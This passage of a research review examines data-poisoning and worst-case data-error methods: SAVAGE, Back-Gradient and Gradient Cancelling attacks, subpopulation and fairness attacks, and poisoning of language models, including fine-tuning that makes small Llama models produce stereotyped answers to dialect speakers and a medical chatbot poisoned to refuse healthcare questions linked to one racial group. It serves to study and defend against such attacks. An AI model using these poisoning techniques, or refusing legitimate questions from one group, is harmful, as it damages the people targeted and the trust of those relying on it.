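However, the shortcuts discarded 76 of the 204 graphs that lowered AUC by 0.16 to 0.24. If a hospital knows that its staff recorded a patient's details before diagnosis, it might reasonably rule out gaps that depend on the diagnosis. It should then turn off the requirement to include the label, because some of the discarded patterns are still harmful. The full list of 5,619 results would show how close beam search comes to the worst graph, but Zhu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

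### Running time and large datasets

The search spends nearly all of its running time rerunning the pipeline, so testing a slow pipeline takes a long time. For the four automated cleaning tools, Zhu and colleagues therefore chose the columns using iterative imputation, which is faster, and then tuned the ranges and probabilities on each tool itself. For BoostClean and H2O, the resulting AUC was within 0.01 of the AUC from a full search on the tool. They don't report this comparison for DiffPrep or AutoSklearn, so a full search might find patterns that do more harm to those two.

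On 30,000 mortgage applications, choosing the columns took between 6 and 11 minutes and tuning took between 13 seconds and 14 minutes, depending on the cleaning method. Zhu and colleagues report a total of under 20 minutes even for DiffPrep, but their figures for that tool add up to about 24. Without the shortcut, DiffPrep took more than three hours.

The researchers estimated that searching the full mortgage dataset, which has 3.2 million rows, would take 17.8 hours, so they searched a 1% sample and applied every pattern from that search to the full dataset. The AUCs were close to those on the sample for all four types of model, and some patterns lowered AUC on the full data by more than 0.15. So a bank with millions of records can probably search a small sample first and then check the most harmful patterns on all its data.

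### How close the result is to a true worst case

Neither beam search nor TPE is guaranteed to find the most harmful pattern. Finding a harmful pattern shows that a pipeline has a weakness, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Zhu and colleagues therefore overstate what SAVAGE can do when they write that it can assure users that their pipeline withstands realistic worst-case errors.

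The search also covers fewer error patterns than the system can describe. A dependency graph can combine several problems, as in the policing example, where patrols determine which records exist and some of the labels are wrong. The search handles one type of error at a time and corrupts only one column. This could matter a great deal for missing values, because an imputer may be able to estimate a person's missing occupation from education, but not if education is missing too. Zhu and colleagues measure the amount of error by the share of rows with at least one error, so erasing both values in the same row would use no more of the budget than erasing one.

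The method can also make the damage look greater than it is. SAVAGE chooses patterns by their scores on the test data, and Zhu and colleagues don't describe a separate set of rows for measuring the final damage. Their reported AUCs therefore appear to come from the same test data, and part of the measured harm may be chance. Suppose 1,000 patterns are equally harmful, and chance gives their measured AUCs a standard deviation of 0.02. If the measurement errors were independent, the lowest AUC would be about 0.065 below the true value. The actual gap should be smaller, because the patterns share the same test rows and their scores tend to rise and fall together.

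Chance can't plausibly explain a fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.39. It could explain part of a much smaller fall, especially in a dataset like India Diabetes, which has only 905 rows. The mortgage experiment is the closest to a check on new data, since 99% of the full dataset was not in the sample. The close match between the sample and full dataset suggests that chance had little influence there, but the sample had about 32,000 rows, far more than India Diabetes. For small datasets, the simplest solution is to set aside some rows before the search and use them only to measure the damage at the end.

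The definition of the worst pattern uses average performance over many random draws. Zhu and colleagues drop the average from the search to save time, so a pattern can also look especially harmful because one draw happened to hit influential rows. Applying the final rule several times with new random numbers would show whether this happened.

The test also depends on having clean data. If a bank has wrongly recorded the same group as defaulters in both its training and test data, a pattern that happened to correct the training labels would lower the measured score, and SAVAGE would report the correction as harmful.

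### Whether the worst pattern could really happen

The most harmful pattern within a budget may be one that no real accident would produce. Zhu and colleagues reply that the user decides what counts as realistic, and can set limits based on past error rates, regulations or the checks a database already makes. The search returns a readable rule, so the user can also reject an unrealistic one and run the search again without it.

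It is much easier to judge whether a rule is realistic than whether a list of altered rows is. But Zhu and colleagues don't report testing whether users can tell realistic rules from unrealistic ones, or rejecting any rule as unrealistic in their own experiments. The budget and the form of the rules are therefore the main limits on their worst results.

A budget alone doesn't make a pattern realistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this in a related problem, where conditions change after a model has been trained. In its example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. With no limits, the worst change is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Restricting the search to the worst-affected 20% of patients can produce the same unrealistic result.

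They solve this by limiting how far each testing rate can move. They express the rate as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that a doctor orders a test and the chance that the doctor doesn't. If doctors test 80% of sick patients, a limit of 1 on the change in log-odds allows rates between about 60% and 92%, so the rate can't fall to zero. A hospital could limit SAVAGE similarly, for instance by capping the probability of a missing value at twice the highest rate it has seen in any department.

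SAVAGE's rules also divide groups more sharply than most real errors do. In the loan example, the chance of a missing outcome is 95% for one group and zero for everyone else. A confusing form would be more likely to cause, say, 20% missing values among older applicants and 5% among younger ones. The rules can't describe that pattern because they only allow errors in rows that match their conditions.

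Judging whether a rule is realistic requires knowing something about how errors arise, and many organisations don't. *MechDetect* (2025), which presents a method for inferring how errors depend on the data, notes that identifying the cause of errors is still hard, particularly in tables with many columns. A user may therefore reject a harmful pattern only because nobody has noticed it yet. A user can also easily accept an unrealistic pattern, since people can invent a plausible explanation for almost any short rule. SAVAGE doesn't estimate how likely a pattern is, so its results can't show whether a severe but unlikely error deserves more attention than a moderate, common one.

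Jackson and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by choosing conditions such as poverty, race and high body weight from published research on disparities and bias. Each condition has an independent justification, but there may be a more harmful pattern that they didn't test. A user could combine the two approaches, because SAVAGE accepts a fixed dependency graph. For example, if a hospital knows that one clinic's form often loses answers from older patients, it could specify those columns and let the search set only the age range and the probability. This would estimate how much harm the known fault could do, but it would miss any fault the hospital doesn't know about.

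## Why poisoning methods that ignore groups find weaker corruptions

Indiscriminate poisoning corrupts training data to lower a model's performance on all inputs, not just on one person or group. Security researchers have developed many such methods, and a developer could use them to test a pipeline. When Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE with two of them on the Adult dataset, SAVAGE did much more damage at small error budgets. But the three methods differ in several ways, so it is less clear why SAVAGE did more damage.

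### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, describe poisoning as one optimisation inside another:

choose the poisoned rows P to maximise L(V, w), where w minimises the training loss on D and P together

D is the clean training data, V is a separate set of clean rows, w is the model's weights, and L is the loss, a penalty for poor predictions. The inner problem is ordinary training, and in the outer problem the attacker chooses the poisoned rows. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds two limits. The number of poisoned rows can't exceed a set fraction of the number of clean ones, and every value has to be possible. For example, a pixel can't be brighter than white.

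The poisoned rows affect the loss only through training, and retraining the model to test every possible change would take far too long. Most methods therefore use gradients, which measure how much the loss would rise or fall after a tiny change to each number in those rows. The attacker can then change all the numbers slightly in the most harmful direction and repeat.

### Two ways to use gradients

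Back-Gradient, from Muñoz-González's team, starts with copies of real training rows and gives them wrong labels. It then adjusts the features of one row at a time, keeping the label fixed. Each adjustment requires calculating how a tiny change in the row would alter the trained weights. Earlier methods calculated this from equations that hold only when training has fully finished, and the calculation took about 1,000 times as long for a model with ten times as many weights. Back-Gradient instead trains for a limited number of steps and works backwards through them to calculate the row's influence. This makes it feasible to attack neural networks, but every training step has to be a smooth update, which rules out decision trees because their splits jump from one value to another.

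In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker knows the training data, the features, the algorithm and the weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues also tested attackers who don't know the algorithm and use a stand-in model. Rows designed to harm one linear model did similar harm to another, but rows designed for a small neural network did much less harm to linear models.

Gradient Cancelling, from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, works in the opposite order. The attacker first picks a bad set of weights and then looks for rows that would make training settle there. Training settles where the gradients of all the rows add up to zero, so the poisoned rows have to cancel out the clean ones:

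average clean gradient + ε × average poisoned gradient = 0

Here ε is the number of poisoned rows divided by the number of clean rows, and the gradients are for changes in the weights.

For example, suppose a least-squares model predicts "yes" when w × x is positive, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as −1. In 100 clean rows, x is 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no", so training gives w = 1. The attacker wants w = −0.05, which would make every prediction wrong. If the loss is half the squared error, each clean row has a gradient of −1.05 at that weight, for a total of −105. A poisoned row with x = 10 and the label "no" has a gradient of 5, so 21 of these rows cancel the total. If x must stay between −1 and 1, a poisoned row contributes at most 0.95, so the attacker needs 111 of them.

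Limiting the values that poisoned rows can take also reduces the damage in practice. When Lu and colleagues added 10% poisoned rows to the MNIST digits, logistic regression lost 63.8 percentage points of accuracy if the poisoned pixels could take any value, but 26.8 points if they had to stay within the range of the clean images.

They also proved that poisoning cannot produce certain bad models unless the share of poisoned rows exceeds a threshold, though a smaller share can still do a lot of harm. In the digits test, the target model was 70.9 points less accurate than the clean one, and they estimated its threshold at 115%, or more poisoned rows than clean ones. Adding 10% was enough to cause most of that loss in accuracy.

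Both methods need the gradients of the model under attack or of a stand-in. Neither was designed for a pipeline that fills in missing values before training.

### The comparison on Adult

Zhu's team prepared the data with BoostClean and measured AUC. Back-Gradient and Gradient Cancelling edit features, so to make the comparison fair, the team limited SAVAGE to missing values, its least harmful type of error. They also corrupted random rows 100 times and kept the worst result.

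| Model | Error budget | Worst of 100 random corruptions | Back-Gradient | Gradient Cancelling | SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression | 30% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 50% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Neural network | 10% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Neural network | 30% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
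| Neural network | 50% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

With logistic regression, SAVAGE did more damage with a 10% budget than either poisoning method did with 30%. At 50%, the three methods were nearly equal, and the remaining difference is too small to mean much because Back-Gradient's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.06 across runs. In the earlier comparison of cleaning methods, SAVAGE lowered AUC only to 0.46 with the same dataset, model, tool and budget.

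With the neural network, SAVAGE kept a large lead even at 50%. Other experiments also suggest that neural networks are harder to poison. In a test with three digits, ten poisoned images among about 1,000 raised logistic regression's error rate from 2% to 4.3%, but had no significant effect on a network with more than 450,000 weights. In the Gradient Cancelling experiments, 10% poisoned rows lowered a three-layer network's accuracy by 9.8 points and logistic regression's by 63.8.

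Zhu and colleagues conclude that poisoning methods fail to reveal how sensitive neural networks are to data errors, but their figures only partly support this. At a 10% budget, SAVAGE harmed the network less than it harmed logistic regression. It harmed the network more at 30% and 50%, but those AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.12. The network also had only ten hidden neurons, so the results are weak evidence about large networks.

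### Possible reasons for the gap

The researchers' main explanation is that poisoning methods pick the rows to modify at random and overlook patterns across rows. Suppose 800 of 10,000 people are women over 60 and the budget is 1,000 rows. A random choice includes about 80 of these women, and the highest count in 100 random choices would typically be about 100. A rule that selects women over 60 can pick all 800. This would explain why random corruption did so little harm, and perhaps why the gap narrowed for logistic regression, since a 50% budget reaches about half of every group even when the rows are picked at random.

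This explanation is weaker for the two gradient methods, because they use random rows only as a starting point. They then change the features, so a row that began as a young man's could end up looking like an older woman's. The starting row matters less the more freely the method can edit it.

Demographic features may restrict that freedom. A gradient step might change a person's sex from 0 to 0.03, which isn't a possible value, and rounding it back to 0 undoes the change. But yes-or-no features don't always stop a gradient method. Back-Gradient raised logistic regression's error rate to as much as 30% on a table of emails with 54 yes-or-no features, when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. However, that training set had only 100 rows, and Muñoz-González and colleagues mention upper and lower bounds on the edited values but no rule keeping them at exactly 0 or 1. Gradient Cancelling's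 published tests were mainly on images, so the Adult dataset was a bigger change for it than for Back-Gradient.

Cleaning steps are another obstacle. A cell is either empty or full, and a median can jump from 1 to 0 when one more value disappears, so there is no gradient to follow. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) gets around this for some imputers by giving every row a probability of losing its value. A small change in that probability slightly changes the average that mean imputation is expected to fill in, which provides a gradient. A neural network sets the probabilities using each row's features and label.

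The attack aimed to make one important feature look irrelevant. In an artificial example, erasing the feature in 8.4% of rows was enough, and accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%. On four real datasets, the attack succeeded whenever its design matched the analyst's way of handling missing values, while the same amount of random missingness never succeeded. These results show that gradients can find harmful patterns of missing values when the method controls which rows lose values, but they don't show that the method could lower AUC as much as SAVAGE. Koyuncu and colleagues don't yet have a smooth version of nearest-neighbour or multiple imputation.

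Poisoning methods may also find weaker corruptions because their many small, separate edits partly offset each other, while a rule changes similar rows in the same way. Zhu and colleagues describe most poisoning methods as making subtle, low-level changes. Offsetting could weaken Back-Gradient, which adjusts one row while the others stay fixed. It is a less convincing explanation for Gradient Cancelling, which adjusts all its rows together towards a single bad model. Both methods also pushed logistic regression's AUC below 0.5 at the largest budget, so their edits can add up.

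### Other differences between the methods

SAVAGE had several advantages unrelated to demographic groups. It tuned its patterns by running BoostClean and training the model each time, and chose them for their effect on AUC in the test data. Back-Gradient normally maximises the loss on a separate validation set, and Gradient Cancelling aims for a particular set of model weights. Either method can damage a model without minimising its AUC.

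The researchers also don't say whether the two methods, when adapted to missing values, erased cells or replaced their contents. If the methods replaced the contents, BoostClean had no new gaps to fill, and the experiment compared two different types of error.

SAVAGE's rules also have to include the label, which could account for much of the damage. About a quarter of the people in Adult earn over $50,000, so a 30% budget is enough to erase a value for all of them without using age, race or sex. The researchers don't report which rules SAVAGE found in this comparison, so the most harmful ones may not have been mainly about demographic groups.

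A rule about groups isn't enough by itself to find a strong corruption, either. In the earlier test of 100 random dependency graphs with a 50% budget, the lowest AUC with BoostClean was 0.81. Back-Gradient reached 0.46 with the same budget and no group rules, though it is unclear how the earlier test drew its graphs.

The damage from poisoning also depends on the dataset. Suya and colleagues tested four leading attacks on linear models, adding poisoned rows equal to 3% of the clean data. The best attack raised logistic regression's error rate by 2.5 percentage points on Adult, from 20.1%, and by 33.1 points on Enron, a collection of emails. They found that datasets are harder to poison when the two classes are far apart relative to their spread and the poisoned rows aren't allowed to be very extreme. This doesn't explain why SAVAGE did better than the two poisoning methods, since all three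 were tested on the same dataset, but the gap could be smaller on data that is easier to poison.

A developer who tested the logistic regression pipeline at a 10% budget with random corruption and both poisoning methods would have seen average AUC fall no lower than 0.79. A pattern of missing values within the same budget lowered it to 0.58. A pipeline that withstands random corruption or these poisoning methods may therefore still fail under concentrated errors. Likewise, a pipeline that withstands SAVAGE could still fail if an attacker adds invented rows, because SAVAGE never adds any.

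### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A fairer test would give a gradient method the same choices as SAVAGE. Both would erase values in one column, with the same budget, and try to lower the same pipeline's AUC. That pipeline could be mean imputation followed by logistic regression, because Koyuncu's team has already worked out the gradients for it. Researchers would measure the final AUC on rows that neither search had used.

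A gradient method that can erase the value in any row could reproduce any of SAVAGE's rules. If it did as much harm as SAVAGE at a 10% budget, the original methods were probably weak because of the edits they could make and the rows they started with, not because they used gradients. If it did less harm, the gradient search would probably be the problem.

That would still leave the role of groups unclear, because both methods could use the label. To separate the effect of groups from that of the label, researchers could replace each row that SAVAGE corrupts with a random row that has the same label and the same value in the column to be erased. The number of missing values and their relation to the label would stay the same, but the missing values would no longer be concentrated in a group. If AUC recovered, the concentration caused the damage, but if AUC stayed low, the label and the erased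 value were enough to cause it. This swap needs no gradients, so it would also work with BoostClean.

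## Deliberate attacks on a chosen group

Subpopulation poisoning, named by Jagielski and colleagues, corrupts the training data to lower a model's performance on one group while leaving its performance on everyone else unchanged. For example, an attacker might want a bank's model to make errors on older women and nobody else. This is harder than indiscriminate poisoning, which succeeds if it lowers performance on anyone, because the errors must not spread to other groups.

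A subpopulation attack falls between two older kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a few specific inputs, such as one person's loan application, and in the second, the attacker targets everyone. A subpopulation attack is closer to the first if the attacker defines the group narrowly and closer to the second if they define it broadly. Unlike an attack on known inputs, it has to work on group members the attacker has never seen. It also differs from a backdoor attack, in which the attacker later adds a hidden signal to an input to trigger the mistake, because the model misclassifies the victims' data without any such change.

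An attack on specific inputs works better when those inputs are similar. Jagielski and colleagues ran an existing attack of this kind on sets of 30 pictures. The model misclassified an average of 13.4% of the pictures when all 30 came from one cluster of similar pictures, compared with 7.2% when they were chosen at random from one class.

### Target damage and collateral damage

Two measures describe the result of an attack. Let D be the clean training data, P the rows the attacker adds, and A the training algorithm. Then A(D) is the clean model and A(D + P) is the poisoned model.

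target damage = Pr[A(D + P) is wrong | in the group] − Pr[A(D) is wrong | in the group]

collateral damage = Pr[A(D + P) is wrong | outside the group] − Pr[A(D) is wrong | outside the group]

The attacker wants the first to be large, the second close to zero, and P small. The researchers calculate both on test data not used in the attack.

The hypothetical attacker in the experiments can add rows but can't change or delete existing ones, and never sees the training data or the trained model, but has similar data from the same source. On the Adult dataset, Jagielski and colleagues defined groups by education, race and sex. With two mislabelled rows added for every group member, a small neural network's accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, a target damage of 14.7 points. A classifier that treated the group as a separate bin would have been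 wrong about nearly all of these women, because the wrong rows outnumbered the right ones. The network shares its weights between groups, which probably explains why the damage was much smaller.

They also attacked a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces. The network received no information about race or age beyond the photographs, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on people over 60 in a category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern faces. For white people aged 30 to 45, accuracy fell by 15.2 percentage points.

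Results for single groups are imprecise. If a group has only five test photographs, two mistakes lower accuracy from 100% to 60%. The researchers also report the worst-hit groups out of many, and some groups will look badly hit by chance. On Adult, the highest target damage was 46.7 points with one wrong row per member but 25 points with two. The researchers attribute this to the unpredictable training of neural networks, but small test groups could also cause it.

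### Groups defined by attributes or by clusters

An attacker can define a group by attributes, such as "women over 60", or use software to find clusters of similar rows. Defining the group by attributes suits an attacker with a grudge against particular people. A cluster may have no simple description, though it can overlap heavily with a demographic group.

Clusters were usually easier to harm than groups defined by attributes. With two wrong rows per member, target damage on Adult averaged 36.7 points in the five worst-hit clusters and 19.5 in the five worst-hit attribute groups. On the face photographs, the averages were 33.5 and 19.2 points.

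This is probably because a model can still treat people of the same sex, race and level of education very differently, while a cluster consists of cases it already treats alike, so what it learns from some members carries over to the others. An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on small pictures of animals and vehicles supports this. Average target damage in the five worst-hit clusters was 18.7 points when they formed clusters from the raw pixels, and 32.7 when they used the network's internal representation of each picture, taken from its last layer.

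With one wrong row per group member, average collateral damage for the worst-hit groups was 2.9 points or less on all four datasets, and close to zero on a collection of film reviews. Even a small amount of collateral damage can add many mistakes, because most people are outside the group. The 2.9-point figure comes from a large network trained on the face photographs, where average target damage was 38.5 points. If the group makes up 1% of 10,000 photographs, the attack adds about 39 mistakes inside the group and about 287 outside it. The group still suffers far more per person, but the attack is less selective than the two percentages suggest.

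### Why some groups are easier to harm

Rose and colleagues made the most systematic study of why some groups are harder to attack than others. They defined 4,338 groups in the Adult dataset by up to three attributes, such as occupation, sex and relationship status, and included only people who earned $50,000 or less. Each attack was meant to make a linear support vector machine predict a high income for at least half of the group. The clean model already did so for 1,602 groups, so 2,736 required an attack. They defined a group's difficulty as the number of rows the attack had to add, divided by the number of clean rows.

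As on the artificial data, the best predictor of difficulty was not a group's size or clean accuracy but the extra loss of a model that gets the group wrong:

extra loss = L(harmful model, D) − L(clean model, D)

L is the training loss on the clean data D, and the harmful model is the best-fitting one the researchers found that misclassifies at least half of the group.

For example, two groups might each have 100 members, with a clean model that is right about everyone. The first group is distinct enough that a model can get all 100 members wrong and still be right about everyone else. Members of the second group are so similar to 300 other people that any model that gets the group wrong also gets those 300 wrong. Before the attack, a harmful model that gets the whole group wrong therefore makes 100 mistakes for the first group and 400 for the second. If training picks the model with the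 fewest mistakes, and the attacker adds wrong rows that only the harmful model fits, the attacker needs 101 rows for the first group and 401 for the second, even though the groups have the same size and clean accuracy.

Real groups can be almost as alike and still differ in how much data an attack must add. Two groups of women in clerical jobs were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. They differed only in relationship status, which was "unmarried" for one and "not in family" for the other. The attack on the unmarried women had to add about 310 rows, or 2% of the training set's size, while the attack on the other group had to add about 1,100 rows, or 7%.

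Rose and colleagues tried to explain such differences in ordinary terms, with partial success. They compared groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly. A group tended to be easier to attack if more of the people matching its description actually earned over $50,000, since those people already pull the model towards predicting a high income. But among groups with 20% to 30% high earners, the difficulty of attacking them still varied widely. So nobody can yet tell from a demographic description alone which groups are most exposed.

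These results cover only linear models, and a better-designed attack might need fewer rows. The measure also counts every wrong prediction as damage, even if it doesn't hurt the person concerned. For example, the attacks made the model overestimate people's incomes, which might help someone applying for a loan.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

In the face experiments, the attack damaged the large network more than a smaller one, and Jagielski and colleagues suspected that larger models learn more group-specific rules. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues tested this idea in *Fragile Giants* (2024) with 1,626 poisoning experiments. On Adult, they used logistic regression and neural networks of several sizes. They also used four language models that label online comments as toxic or harmless, and three image networks that predict the gender of celebrities from photographs. They defined all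 the groups by attributes and flipped existing labels instead of adding rows.

With two-thirds of a group's labels flipped, average target damage was 89% higher in the largest model than in the smallest on Adult, 45% higher on the comments and 22% higher on the photographs. With half the labels flipped, it was 82% higher on Adult, 27% higher on the comments and the same on the photographs. These figures all concern accuracy within the group.

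The effect of model size varied by group, which the averages hide. In one group of 314 harmless comments that mention Buddhists, the attack lowered accuracy by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 points in a larger one. After the attack, most of these comments were labeled "toxic". The larger model evidently learned this as a rule about the group, while the smallest one kept classifying these comments like the rest. In the biggest groups, model size made almost no difference, because there were enough wrong labels for any of the models to learn them. In the smallest groups, the attack lowered accuracy by an average of only 4 points on the comments and 9 on the photographs.

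Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on very small groups defined by attributes are infeasible. That is probably too strong, since some of the badly damaged clusters in the earlier experiments had only a few dozen members. The conclusion may hold for groups whose members aren't similar in any of the model's learned features.

Gupta and colleagues found that damage tends to increase with group size. This seems to contradict Rose and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Gupta and colleagues flipped a fixed share of each group's labels, so larger groups received more wrong labels in total. Rose and colleagues counted how many rows it took to do a fixed amount of damage. The two teams also used different types of model.

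The trend with model size is plausible and fits the mammogram experiments by Stanley and colleagues, in which errors harmed a group far more when the network could recognise that group. But all the language models in these tests are tiny by current standards, so applying the trend to today's largest models is an extrapolation.

### When the most harmful errors lie outside the group

An attack can harm a group without changing the group's own records. Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE, their search for worst-case error patterns, with the method of Jagielski and colleagues on 20 randomly chosen groups in the Adult dataset. Both methods introduced the same number of label errors, and SAVAGE was set to lower AUC within the group. In more than 90% of cases, SAVAGE lowered the group's AUC by over twice as much as the other method did.

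Zhu and colleagues explain that the rival method always corrupts the target group's data, while SAVAGE can put errors anywhere. Errors outside the target group can harm it whenever the groups share model weights. For example, enough wrong labels among highly educated men could make a linear model's weight on education negative. The model would then rank women over 60 in the wrong order, even though all their own labels are correct.

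The comparison also favoured SAVAGE because Zhu and colleagues report only AUC, whereas the older method tries to raise the error rate. An attack can raise the error rate without lowering AUC. Suppose 80% of the women with a degree and 40% of those without one are true "yes" cases, and an attacker adds one false "no" row for every woman. The recorded shares fall to 40% and 20%, so a classifier that predicts the more common label at each education level predicts "no" for all the women. Its accuracy on the women with degrees drops from 80% to 20%, but they still rank above the women without degrees, so AUC doesn't change. The older method may therefore have done damage that AUC doesn't capture.

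SAVAGE also wasn't required to avoid harming people outside the chosen group. Reversing the weight on education would harm most people in the data, and Zhu and colleagues don't report the effect on everyone else. The experiment is therefore good evidence that errors in other people's records can harm a group, but it doesn't show that SAVAGE is better at harming one group alone.

Attacks on medical imaging data can also harm a group other than the one targeted. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) used 26,684 chest X-rays to train networks to detect signs of pneumonia. In each experiment they chose one group by sex, age or both, and relabelled between 5% and 100% of its pneumonia cases as healthy. They measured how much faster the rate of missed cases rose in each group than in the test set as a whole. When they relabelled cases among female patients under 20, missed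 cases rose among male patients of the same age, while the targeted group was hardly affected. Relabelling cases among male patients under 20 harmed both sexes.

Most of the other attacks did affect the group they targeted. Women were slightly more vulnerable than men, and patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group. The bias against women persisted when the researchers tested the networks on X-rays from two outside collections.

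Kulkarni and colleagues call these attacks undetectable, meaning that overall performance hardly changes. Their measure provides limited support for this, because it tracks the difference between a group and the whole test set, which can widen even if everyone gets worse. Anyone who compared missed diagnoses by sex and age on correctly labelled images would detect the attacks, and the researchers found the harm this way.

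### Attacks on fairness measures

Some attackers might want to widen the gap between two groups instead of raising the error rate in one. For example, if the true positive rate is 0.8 for men and 0.7 for women, an attack that raises the men's rate to 1.0 triples the gap without lowering the women's rate.

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) describe the extreme case, a classifier that predicts "yes" for everyone in one group and "no" for everyone in the other. If the equalized odds gap is defined as the larger of the differences between the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates, this classifier's gap is 1, the highest possible value. Chan and Tong prove that an attacker who can add unlimited training rows can always make a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats features as independent, behave this way.

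The attack was tested on men and women as the two groups, using four types of model and three datasets: German credit records, a survey of drug use, and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. When the attacker added as many poisoned rows as there were clean ones, the equalized odds gap reached 1 for four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Two earlier attacks never produced a gap of 1 with the same number of added rows.

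The attack is meant to preserve accuracy so that nobody notices it, but accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, by 4 to 42 percentage points. It fell by more than 18 points in every combination except the nearest-neighbour model on COMPAS, where the gap also widened least, by 0.16.

A model can't follow gender completely and stay accurate unless gender already predicts the answer well, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Based on the numbers of men and women with each label in Chan and Tong's data, predicting from gender alone would be right about 62% of the time on the German records, 59% on the drug survey and 51% on COMPAS. Chan and Tong show that an attacker with a very large budget can create extreme unfairness, but a bank that monitored only accuracy would still have noticed most of their attacks.

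Fairness attacks are also possible in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together by sharing updates to it instead of their data. One dishonest participant can send biased updates. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence, cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues that increased disparity between groups by up to 90%. This increase is relative to the original gap, so it could be serious or trivial. For example, a 90% increase would turn a gap of 0.05 into 0.095.

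### Language models

Language models produce text, so researchers need other measures of harm to a group, such as toxicity. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, studied African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They fine-tuned two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions mixed with up to 200 poisoned examples, which paired questions in the dialect with responses based on racial stereotypes. They then asked the models equivalent questions in the dialect and in standard English, and scored the toxicity of the answers with a separate classifier.

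The table shows the toxicity scores, rounded to one decimal place. A higher score is worse.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples (approx.) | 1B, dialect | 1B, standard | 3B, dialect | 3B, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
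| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

In every row, answers to questions in the dialect were more toxic than answers to questions in standard English, and sometimes much more toxic. This is reasonable evidence that a few hundred examples can make a small model treat speakers of one dialect worse.

The researchers also conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but the table doesn't support this. The larger model had the higher dialect score in three of the six poisoned conditions and the lower score in the other three. With 200 poisoned examples, adding more ordinary examples nearly tripled the smaller model's score and reduced the larger model's almost to zero. These opposite changes suggest that scores vary a lot by chance between training runs, and the table gives no estimate of that variation.

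Abbas and colleagues also used GPT-4o to detect racial stereotypes in the answers. It flagged 72% of the larger Llama model's answers when poisoned examples made up 5% of the data, including some politely worded answers that the toxicity classifier would miss. For another small model, Qwen, the share was 34% with four poisoned examples and 42% with 200 among 4,000 ordinary ones. The published table has no figure for Qwen without poisoning, so it is unclear how much of the stereotyping the attack caused. None of these measures tests accuracy, and a model could do well on factual questions and still insult some of its users.

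Attackers can also harm a group by making a model refuse to answer. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, made a medical chatbot refuse healthcare questions linked to one racial group by poisoning 1% of its fine-tuning data. The chatbot's answer rate then differed between groups by 23 percentage points. A test that graded only the chatbot's answers would miss this, because those answers could all be correct.

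### Evidence outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, researchers poisoned their own copies of data and models. None of the studies documents a real attacker who corrupted training data to harm a demographic group. Abbas and colleagues list the lack of tests on real applications as a limitation.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides real-world evidence that outsiders can get poisoned text into the web data that developers use to train language models, at a practical scale. It reports no attacks on speakers of less widely used languages, but warns that they may be especially exposed because an attacker needs less text to fill a large share of what is available in their language.

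Poisoning a bank's or hospital's records is harder, because the attacker first needs access to them. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that someone could still alter medical labels through biased labelling software, a financial conflict of interest or a breach of the computer system. These routes are plausible, but the researchers don't report that anyone has used them.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because deliberate label errors can easily pass for accidental ones.

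## What cleaning, fairness-aware training and robust training can repair

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can remove suspicious rows, change how much each row counts, or restrict what the model may learn. Every method assumes something about how mislabeled rows differ from correctly labeled ones, or about which information in the table is reliable. Random errors usually satisfy these assumptions, but errors concentrated in one group often don't.

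### Removing rows that look wrong

TRIM trains a model on all the data, drops the rows that the model fits worst (those with the highest losses), and retrains on the rest. It then recalculates the loss of every row, including the dropped ones, and repeats until the set of dropped rows stops changing. The user has to specify how many rows to drop.

TRIM removes the rows with the highest losses, which works if the model mostly learns the right pattern. For example, a classifier might predict the majority label in each bin of similar people. If 400 of the 1,000 labels in a bin are wrong, the classifier still predicts the correct label, and the 400 wrong rows have the highest losses. If 600 are wrong, it predicts the wrong label, and TRIM removes the 400 correct rows first. With such a classifier, TRIM therefore picks out the wrong rows only in bins where the predictions were already right. It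 can also remove correct labels that are unusual, such as those of the few high earners in a low-paid occupation.

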